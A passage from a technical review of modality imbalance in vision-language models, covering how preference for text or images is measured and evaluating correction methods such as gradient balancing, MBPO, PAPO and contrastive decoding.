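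Xiu and colleagues applied the method to 26 open models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. They used the model's prediction as Y, so their results show what influenced the model's answer, not what would have led to the right one. To estimate the effect of one input, they replaced the internal vectors of the other with random noise. Synergy was high on MMBench, a general test, and on POPE, which tests for hallucination by asking about objects in images. On a medical benchmark and another hallucination test, synergy was lower and information unique to language was higher. Some model families consistently relied more on synergy and others more on language.

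Information unique to vision was small throughout, but this does not show that the models neglected their images. The language input includes the question, and a model given only the picture has little basis for choosing an option, so almost any use of the picture will appear as synergy. Removal tests try to estimate how much the image contributes once the question is known, and Xiu and colleagues measure something close to this.

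Redundant information poses a different problem, because a model can ignore one source without losing accuracy until the other fails. Xie and Alanwar observed this in a robot controller given images and written instructions. In a scene where only the instruction identified the task, the controller completed the instructed task in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout also identified the task, it ignored the instruction and succeeded in 0% of trials when the layout and instruction conflicted. Reliability weighting would have kept some weight on the instruction.

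### Several measures of one run

Different measures of imbalance can give conflicting results for the same run. Suppose a model answers 100 questions on which its text and image conflict. Its answer matches the text on 60, the image on 35 and neither on 5. Each prompt has 50 text tokens and 600 image tokens, and the text and the image each receive half of the attention.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
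|---|---|---|
| Text selection rate | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Text preference ratio | 60 / (60 + 35) | 63% |
| Text's share of attention | 50% of the total | 50% |
| Modality Dominance Index | (50% / 50) / (50% / 600) | 12 |
| Attention Efficiency Index | 50% / (50 / 650) | 6.5 |

The same run shows a moderate preference for text, equal attention and a twelvefold dominance of text, and all three results are correct. The first two measures describe answers and differ only in how they treat the five unclassified ones. The last two depend on the number of tokens. If the encoder used 150 image tokens and nothing else changed, the dominance index would fall to 3 and the efficiency index to 2.

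The answers may not show a preference either. Suppose the model could not recognise the picture in 25 of the 100 cases and sensibly followed the text in all 25. In the other 75, it followed the text 35 times and the image 35 times, a text preference ratio of 50%. The apparent preference for text came entirely from the pictures it could not recognise.

Even with this correction, the measures do not show whether the balance is right. With the reliabilities in the opening example, the model should have followed the image in all 100 conflicts. If the text had been right 90% of the time and the image 60%, the model should have followed the text every time.

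### Text dominance and visual preference

Deng and colleagues reported "blind faith in text" in vision-language models, while Yan and colleagues found that most omni-modal models prefer images. Their results overlap more than these summaries suggest. Three of the ten models Deng and colleagues tested followed the image more often than the text when everyday photographs had false captions. In Yan and colleagues' three-way test, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a text preference ratio of 9% if only answers matching the text or the image are counted. That is almost the same as Claude Sonnet's ratio in the false-caption test.

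Differences between the models probably explain part of the disagreement, since models also differ on the same test. But the two studies had no models in common, so they cannot show that omni-modal training causes a preference for images. Two of the older vision-language models that Hua and colleagues tested also favoured images without being omni-modal.

The wording of the question is a less convincing explanation. Deng and colleagues used prompts that should have favoured the image, whereas Yan and colleagues asked only what the example was "mainly about". If wording were the main cause, Deng and colleagues should have found the stronger preference for images, unless models take "mainly about" to refer to the picture.

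The texts also differed. Yan and colleagues used short sentences made from a template, whereas most of Deng and colleagues' false descriptions were meant to contain enough information to answer the question. Longer or more specific text may be more persuasive, but more complex text can be less so. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) studied five sets of mismatched images and texts and found that models shifted towards the image as the text became more complex. Barua and colleagues point out that the harder text may have provided weaker evidence, or the models may have changed how they weighted it. Testing the text alone at each level of complexity would help distinguish these explanations.

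The best-supported explanation is that models are more skilled with one input than the other. In Barua and colleagues' test, the undamaged text provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image, measured by the models' own confidence, partly because the text stated its answer while the image needed interpretation. Qwen3.5-4B gave images more weight than text on all three datasets. But after weighting, the text contributed 0.95 times as much as the image on scanned documents and 1.94 times as much on photographs of real-world scenes. This difference matches the change in the model's preference between the two datasets.

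This could also explain much of the difference between the two original studies. Yan and colleagues often used very different options, such as a train and a piano, so a model needed only a rough idea of what the picture showed. Many of Deng and colleagues' questions required a detail, such as which vegetable was on a pizza. But Yan and colleagues did not restrict their results to inputs that each model could identify when presented alone, so the explanation remains untested.

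Researchers could separate most of these causes with one experiment that gives both sets of pictures to Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5-Omni, a related model that also takes audio. They would combine each picture with short and long texts and with both kinds of question, and also test every input alone. If the models still differed after accounting for their single-input results, that would suggest the cause is in the models themselves. A change that appeared only with the new question would suggest an effect of wording.

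### Minimum controls

A sound measurement of modality preference needs at least the following:

1. Test the question alone, with each input separately and with both.
2. Tell the model which source to trust, or report the result as a preference and not as an error.
3. Swap the answers that the two inputs support, and vary the order of the inputs and of the answer options.
4. Include text that agrees with the image. A model that rejects all text would do perfectly on a test made only of false captions.
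5. Vary the quality of each input in several steps, and edit images at the size the model receives. A single level cannot separate the strength of the evidence from the weight that the model gives it.
6. Present the same conflict within one modality, as Billa did with two transcripts.
7. Report answers that match neither source, and give token counts and total attention alongside any attention index.

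Whether the measured balance is right also depends on how often each source is correct in ordinary use. Suppose captions are right 98% of the time, a model reads pictures correctly 90% of the time, and there are two possible answers. If the errors are independent, the caption is right in 84% of the cases where it disagrees with the model's reading of the picture, so the model should usually follow the caption. A benchmark in which every conflicting caption is false would count following the caption as wrong every time.

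## Attempts to correct the balance

A model could resist every false caption by ignoring captions, but it would then lose the help of accurate ones and might trust misleading images too readily. Judging a correction therefore requires separate tests with inputs that agree, with wrong text and with wrong images. Researchers usually run the first test, sometimes the second and rarely the third.

Attempts to correct the imbalance also test what causes it. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias*, name three main causes: the training data, language models that are more capable than the encoders attached to them, and training objectives that do not encourage a model to use every input. Changing one of these while holding the others fixed can show that it affects the balance, but not that it caused the original imbalance.

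### Joining modalities in one training example

Wu, Kale and Raghunathan compared two ways of arranging the same training data. In dataset-level mixing, the model trains on both kinds of data, but each example contains only one kind. In instance-level mixing, they join one example of each kind into a single prompt, such as a text instruction followed by a picture and a question about it. They add the sentence "Reply to both user instructions" and train the model to write both replies. The two instructions are unrelated and do not contradict each other.

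They expected dataset-level mixing to fail because an offset in one modality's attention scores cancels out when a prompt contains only that modality. If the offset makes the scores for Chinese tokens too low, a prompt in Chinese alone gives the same loss with or without the offset, so the gradient with respect to the offset is zero and no amount of Chinese-only data will correct it. In a joined prompt, the offset draws attention away from the Chinese instruction while the model is writing the Chinese reply. This raises the loss, so training can reduce the offset.

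This argument works well for two languages but less well for images. An ordinary question about a picture already puts words and image tokens in the same prompt, so an offset between them would affect the loss. Ordinary examples lack a second body of text that the model has to ignore while it uses the picture.

In the language test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3 on English and Chinese sets of 67,000 instructions each. Instance-level mixing cut the attention imbalance by a factor of four and raised the detection of contradictions by 37%. In the image test, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, and instance-level mixing reduced the imbalance by 34% and doubled the detection rate. Dataset-level mixing achieved little in either test. Both versions used the same data, so the arrangement of the examples must have made the difference.

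It is less clear that attention was the reason. The joined examples teach a model to respond to each part of its prompt in turn. When the image and the text contradict each other, a reply of this kind is likely to reveal the contradiction, so the model could improve on this test without weighing the two any better.

The correct response in this test is to report the conflict, so a model that switched from always following the text to always following the image would not score any higher. The method needs no new data, and the fine-tuned model also improved on ordinary benchmarks, by 2.4% on HardBLINK, 2.4% and 4.4% on two parts of SAT, and 1.2% on MMMU.

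### Fine-tuning on true, false and irrelevant text

Deng and colleagues trained models on the kind of conflict in their pizza test. They used only 1,000 examples, split equally among five types: text without a picture, ordinary picture questions, and picture questions with matching, corrupted or irrelevant text. The table shows accuracy on VQAv2 before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Picture only | Matching text | Corrupted text | Irrelevant text |
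|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, original | 79.5% | 92.3% | 28.7% | 79.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, fine-tuned | 77.5% | 87.6% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 85.5% | 92.8% | 50.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 84.2% | 87.0% | 82.7% | 84.0% |

Fine-tuning made both LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL much more resistant to false text, but each lost about 5 points of accuracy when the text was accurate. If every prompt has either matching or corrupted text, fine-tuning raises overall accuracy only when more than 10% of the texts are corrupted for LLaVA-NeXT, or more than 15% for Qwen2-VL. If only 2% were corrupted, the original Qwen2-VL would be right 91.9% of the time and the fine-tuned version 86.9%.

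Fine-tuning seems to have changed the two models in different ways. Matching text raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy by 7.3 points over the picture alone before fine-tuning, but by only 2.8 afterwards. The model now makes little use of text, whether true or false. LLaVA-NeXT still gains 10.1 points from matching text, down from 12.9, so it has become better at telling true text from false. It is unclear how it does this, because GPT-4o wrote both kinds of text for training and testing, and the false text may share some recognisable feature.

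The improvement carried over unevenly to other tasks. Averaged over the three kinds of text, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 72.3% on recognising brands and from 51.1% to 56.2% on scanned documents, but only from 41.0% to 41.6% on mathematics. Adding more training examples also reduced the model's reliance on corrupted text from 58% to 25%, while its reliance on matching text stayed about the same.

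In all this data, the picture supports the right answer. A model could therefore do well on the tests by learning to trust the picture whenever it conflicts with the text, and its scores would not reflect the harm this does when the picture is misleading.

### Balancing gradients

Older corrections follow from the theory of competition between encoders. If one encoder dominates because it learns faster, slowing it down should give the other time to learn. OGM-GE, which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares how strongly each modality's output supports the right class and scales down the gradient of the stronger one. It also adds random noise to the updates, meant to help the network generalise. The method assumes that the two outputs should be equal, and it works only with late fusion.

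Li, Li and colleagues removed both restrictions in adaptive gradient modulation (AGM). They first estimate each modality's share of the network's output. With two modalities, the first one's share is

φ₁ = ½ · [f(1, 2) − f(2) + f(1)]

where f(1, 2) is the output with both inputs, and f(1) and f(2) are the outputs with the other input set to zero. Let s₁ be the average log-probability that φ₁ gives to the right class. The method then multiplies the first modality's gradient by κ₁:

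r₁ = exp(s₁ − s₂)

κ₁ = exp(−α · (r₁ − τ₁))

Here τ₁ is the same ratio as r₁ but calculated from running averages of s₁ and s₂, and α sets the strength of the correction. (The paper's text defines s with the opposite sign, but only the version in its algorithm slows the stronger modality.)

Suppose s is −0.5 for text and −1.5 for images, with running averages of −0.7 and −1.2. For text, r is 2.72 and τ is 1.65, so with α = 1 the text gradient shrinks to 34% of its original size. For images, r is 0.37 and τ is 0.61, so the image gradient grows to 127%. If the gap in s stayed at its running average, both multipliers would be 1. AGM therefore leaves a lasting difference between modalities uncorrected and rescales the gradients only when the difference departs from its running average.

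Li, Li and colleagues reported that AGM outperformed earlier balancing methods, but Kaffeza and colleagues got little benefit from any of the methods. They tested them on their sentiment networks with two sets of video clips, MOSI and MOSEI, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Two of the methods adjust the loss instead of the gradients. PMR gives more weight to the modality whose features separate the classes less well, and ReconBoost trains the encoders in turn so that each corrects the others' errors. The table shows the change in accuracy from ordinary joint training, in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

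| Method | Sound and video, MOSI | Sound and video, MOSEI | Text and video, MOSI | Text and video, MOSEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGM-GE | −2.45 | −0.15 | −0.85 | −0.41 |
| AGM | −1.20 | +0.16 | +0.26 | +0.16 |
| PMR | −3.41 | −0.11 | +1.16 | +0.30 |
| ReconBoost | −7.64 | +0.59 | +0.44 | +0.79 |
| Encoders trained separately first | −3.47 | 0.00 | +1.37 | +1.23 |

None of the four balancing methods helped in all four settings. With text and video, the simpler approach of training each encoder separately before combining them did better than any of these methods. The gains also depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. ReconBoost gained 0.79 points with Adam but lost 0.09 with plain stochastic gradient descent.

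Kaffeza and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly treat fast learning as a sign of undue influence. To test this, they built artificial data in which one modality was quick to learn. In one version, that modality was also informative on new examples, and OGM-GE lowered test accuracy from 99.2% to 97.4% by suppressing it. In the other version, the modality's link to the answer held only in the training data. OGM-GE suppressed it again, which was appropriate here, but accuracy stayed at 10.1%.

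A third artificial task required both inputs. A hidden bit determined which input held the answer for each example. One input contained a random bit and the other contained that bit combined with the hidden bit, so neither alone revealed where the answer was. Ordinary joint training reached 88% accuracy and OGM reached 76%. Both modalities had the same training loss, so OGM could not detect that the network needed them together.

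The most telling result came from calculating AGM's multipliers from separate data instead of the training batch. Text became less dominant and video contributed more, but accuracy hardly improved, so the task did not need an even balance. Removing redundant image tokens from LLaVA-1.5 similarly made attention per token more even but barely changed accuracy.

A single correction for the whole dataset may also be too crude. With the best fixed weighting of the modalities, chosen using the test answers, the networks reached 79.9% on MOSI and 81.8% on MOSEI. Choosing the best weighting for each clip, again using the test answers, raised these scores to 88.6% and 89.6%. This overstates the possible gain, because a clip counted as correct if any weighting happened to get it right.

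### Preference training

Preference training gives a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, use worse answers that are meant to come from the language model's prior. To find suitable better answers, they measure how much an answer depends on the image:

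image information gain = log p(answer | question, image) − log p(answer | question, blank image)

An answer with a probability of 2% given the picture and 0.1% given a blank image has a gain of ln 20, or 3.0. The method, MBPO, has four steps:

1. It selects 10,000 examples with a high gain from an existing set of 163,000 and uses their answers as the better ones.
2. It alters each image slightly in 20 steps, each time changing the pixels in the direction that makes the better answer less probable.
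3. It asks the model the same question about the altered image and uses the reply as the worse answer.
4. It trains the model with a reward of 2 for the better answer and 0 for the worse one. It also trains on about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions, for which the model writes 16 answers each and gets a reward for the correct ones.

Training takes about three hours on four H100 processors. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including versions trained on only part of the data. The second column gives the share of image descriptions that mention an object missing from the image. MMVet is a general test.

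| Version | Descriptions with an invented object | MMVet score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.1% | 62.2 |
| Worse answers from random noise only | 12.4% | 61.5 |
| Worse answers from altered images only | 7.5% | 61.3 |
| Rewards for correct answers only | 9.1% | 63.0 |
| Full MBPO | 6.4% | 64.4 |

The altered images were much more effective than random noise. But rewarding correct answers on ordinary questions achieved almost two thirds of the full reduction, without any training pairs designed to correct imbalance. The rate of invented objects can also fall because a model mentions fewer objects, so it does not directly measure how well the model uses the image.

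It is also unclear whether the worse answers come from the prior. Asked which historical landmarks were visible, Qwen2-VL-7B named the Colosseum and the Pantheon when given the altered image, but said only that there was a castle when given an image with random noise. Liu, Xiong and colleagues attribute the first answer to the language model. But altering an image to make one answer less likely may add false visual evidence for another, in which case the model would be using the image it was given. The low information gain of the worse answers does not rule this out, because a wrong answer will usually be improbable given the original image, whatever produced it.

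When the text was only a question, MBPO maintained or slightly improved accuracy on most benchmarks. These benchmarks did not test it with captions that contradict the picture or with pictures that contradict accurate text.

### Learning from a closer view

*OPD-V* starts from a measure of attention. For a response y to an image c, it divides the attention paid to the image by the attention paid to text, summed over all the tokens of the response:

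ρ(c; y) = Σ attention to image / (Σ attention to text + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio was highest when the model received a magnified crop of the relevant part of the image, lower for the original image, and lowest for a version of the crop with a black rectangle over part of it.

The training method uses these three views. The model being trained, the student, answers a question from the original image. Two copies of the model then score each token of that answer, one with the magnified crop and the other with the partly hidden crop. The margin for a token is

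δ = log p(token | crop) − log p(token | partly hidden crop)

If the student writes "red", and the copy with the clear crop gives that word a probability of 0.8 while the other copy gives it 0.2, the margin is ln 4, or 1.39. Both copies might give a word such as "the" a probability of 0.9, making the margin zero. Training uses only the tokens with positive margins, about half of the total, and gives more weight to those with larger margins. It moves the student's probabilities on these tokens towards those of the copy with the clear crop.

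The researchers trained on 6,200 synthetic examples and tested on six sets of questions, most of them about fine details in high-resolution images. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B after different kinds of training.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 69.7% |
| OPD-V, partly hidden crop only | 72.0% |
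| OPD-V, clear crop only | 74.6% |
| Vision-OPD, an earlier method that uses crops | 77.1% |
| OPD-V, both crops | 80.0% |

The full method also outscored the much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 79.3% with only one look at each image. The method raised the accuracy of three other Qwen models by 4.1 to 7.9 points. In standard self-distillation, a copy of the model that has the right answer scores the student's tokens, and each training step for the 4B model took 352 seconds. The full method took 240 seconds per step despite the extra copy, partly because the responses were shorter.

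These are large gains, but they may come mostly from better perception. The clear crop supplies details that the student missed, and the benchmarks test perception of small details. Training with the clear crop alone accounts for 10.3 of the 15.7 points, and Vision-OPD, which does not try to correct imbalance, gained 12.8. The training loss also does not include the attention ratio. Comparing both the attention ratio on the same images and accuracy on false captions before and after training would show whether the balance itself had changed. Like MBPO, the method assumes that the image is right.

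### Rewards for using the image

Reinforcement learning has become a common way to train models to reason. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them against the known answer, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A correct guess from the question's wording gets the same reward as a correct answer based on the image. *Artemis* (2025) argues that rewarding only the outcome therefore tends to strengthen a model's existing priors and produces reasoning that reads well but does not depend on the image.

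Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, adds a bonus for answers that depend on the picture. It compares the probability of an answer given the full image with its probability when 60% of the image patches are hidden:

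r = p(answer | question, image) / p(answer | question, partly hidden image)

bonus = γ · (r − log r − 1)

If hiding the patches cuts an answer's probability to a quarter, r is 4 and the expression in brackets is 1.61. If hiding them makes the answer four times as likely, r is 0.25 and the expression is still positive, at 0.64. The bonus therefore rewards any effect of the image, helpful or not, and only the reward for correct answers favours the helpful ones.

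Training with PAPO reduced perception errors by 30.5%. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, average accuracy over nine scores rose from 58.8% to 61.7%. Accuracy on one counting test rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, which accounts for 61% of that gain. The average gain on the other eight scores was 1.3 points. The paper's largest overall improvement, a relative gain of 17.5%, comes from a comparison with a model whose ordinary training had collapsed in its later stages.

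PAPO's training can also collapse when it pushes a model too hard towards the image. With γ at 0.02, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9%, but at 0.04 its accuracy fell to 34.4%, well below the 47.9% it reached without the bonus. A collapsed 7-billion-parameter model inserted unrelated words into its reasoning, and such text can be useless even if it is highly sensitive to the image. Wang, Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising randomness in the model's output. Hiding the whole image instead of 60% of it made collapse more likely and gave smaller gains, which they attribute to the model learning to attend to the image regardless of its content.

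They also checked for the opposite fault by attaching images of random noise to text-only questions from MMLU-Pro. PAPO did as well as ordinary training or better, so it had not taught the model to rely on a meaningless picture. A harder test would attach a clear picture that suggests a wrong answer, since noise does not suggest any particular answer.

Other methods try to reward the model for using the image at particular points in the answer. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) measures how much removing the image changes the model's prediction for each token, and uses this to decide which tokens get credit for a correct answer. In "the sign is red, so the car must stop", the word "red" would get more credit than "so". This avoids PAPO's requirement that every token depend on the image.

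*Faithful-MR1* (2026) hides only the image region that annotators have marked as containing the evidence, and finds the tokens whose predictions change. A correct answer earns an extra reward if the model attends to the image more at those tokens than at others. Hiding the region tests whether it causally affects the predictions, but the reward depends on attention, and a model can attend to an image without using it.

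Another approach rewards the description of the image that the model writes before reasoning. *Perception Before Reasoning* (2025) scores these descriptions by their similarity to the image, as judged by another model, and by the share of keywords they include from a stronger model's description. The keyword score penalises omissions, but a description with every keyword would get full marks even if it also mentioned objects that aren't in the image. If the stronger model relied on a prior instead of the image, the model being trained would learn to copy the mistake.

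### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding changes how a model chooses its words and, like raising attention weights or amplifying selected heads, requires no further training. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced a version for images. It builds on the observation that when noise obscures a picture, models hallucinate more objects that are common in their training data or often appear together, such as those usually found near a dining table. The method therefore runs the model on a distorted image to estimate the prior, then subtracts that estimate.

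At each step, the model computes a score for every possible next word, once with the original image and once with a distorted or absent one. It then combines them:

new score = (1 + α) · score with image − α · score with distorted image

The number α sets the strength of the correction. As *MAD* (2026) explains, a word that depends on the image should score much lower when the image is distorted, while a word that comes from the prior should keep its score.

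Suppose a model is describing the pirate with an eagle on his shoulder and has only two words to choose from. With α = 1, the calculation is:

| Word | Score with image | Score with distorted image | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| parrot | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2 × 3.0 − 2.8 = 3.2 |
| eagle | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |

Before the correction, the softmax gives "eagle" a probability of 38%. Afterwards, it gives 79%.

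The subtraction can also favour absurd words. If "teapot" scored −3 with the image and −11 without it, its new score would be 5.0, the highest of the three. To prevent this, a plausibility constraint removes any word whose original probability is below a set fraction of the top word's. With the fraction at 10%, "teapot" is removed because its original probability is only 0.25% of that of "parrot".

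The image originally raised the model's log-odds for "eagle" by 1.8, from −2.3 to −0.5. Contrastive decoding counts this contribution twice, which brings the log-odds to 1.3. It would do the same if the image were misleading. Suppose the bird is a parrot and the caption correctly says so, but a poor photograph makes it look like an eagle. With the same scores, contrastive decoding would change the model's correct answer, "parrot", to "eagle". The method does not account for which source is more reliable, so on its own it cannot prevent the model from relying too much on the image.

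It also has practical drawbacks. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) notes that the model has to run twice for every token, and reports that the image's influence still fades as the text gets longer. *ClearSight* (2025) reports that subtracting the language prior makes the text less coherent, as one would expect, since the prior also includes the model's knowledge of how sentences fit together.

The more serious objection is that the subtraction itself may not reduce errors. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls the method's improvements on POPE, the yes/no test about objects in pictures, highly misleading. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) concludes that contrastive decoding does not reduce object hallucination. It attributes the whole improvement in free-form descriptions to the plausibility constraint.

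For example, suppose a model gives "eagle" a probability of 60% and twenty other birds 2% each. If it picks words at random according to these probabilities, it will name the wrong bird 40% of the time. The constraint removes every word below 6%, so only "eagle" remains and the error disappears without any subtraction. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable word, would have the same effect with half the computation. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding* therefore recommends comparing any such method with greedy decoding. If the improvement disappears in that comparison, it came from less random word choice and is no evidence that the language prior caused the original errors.
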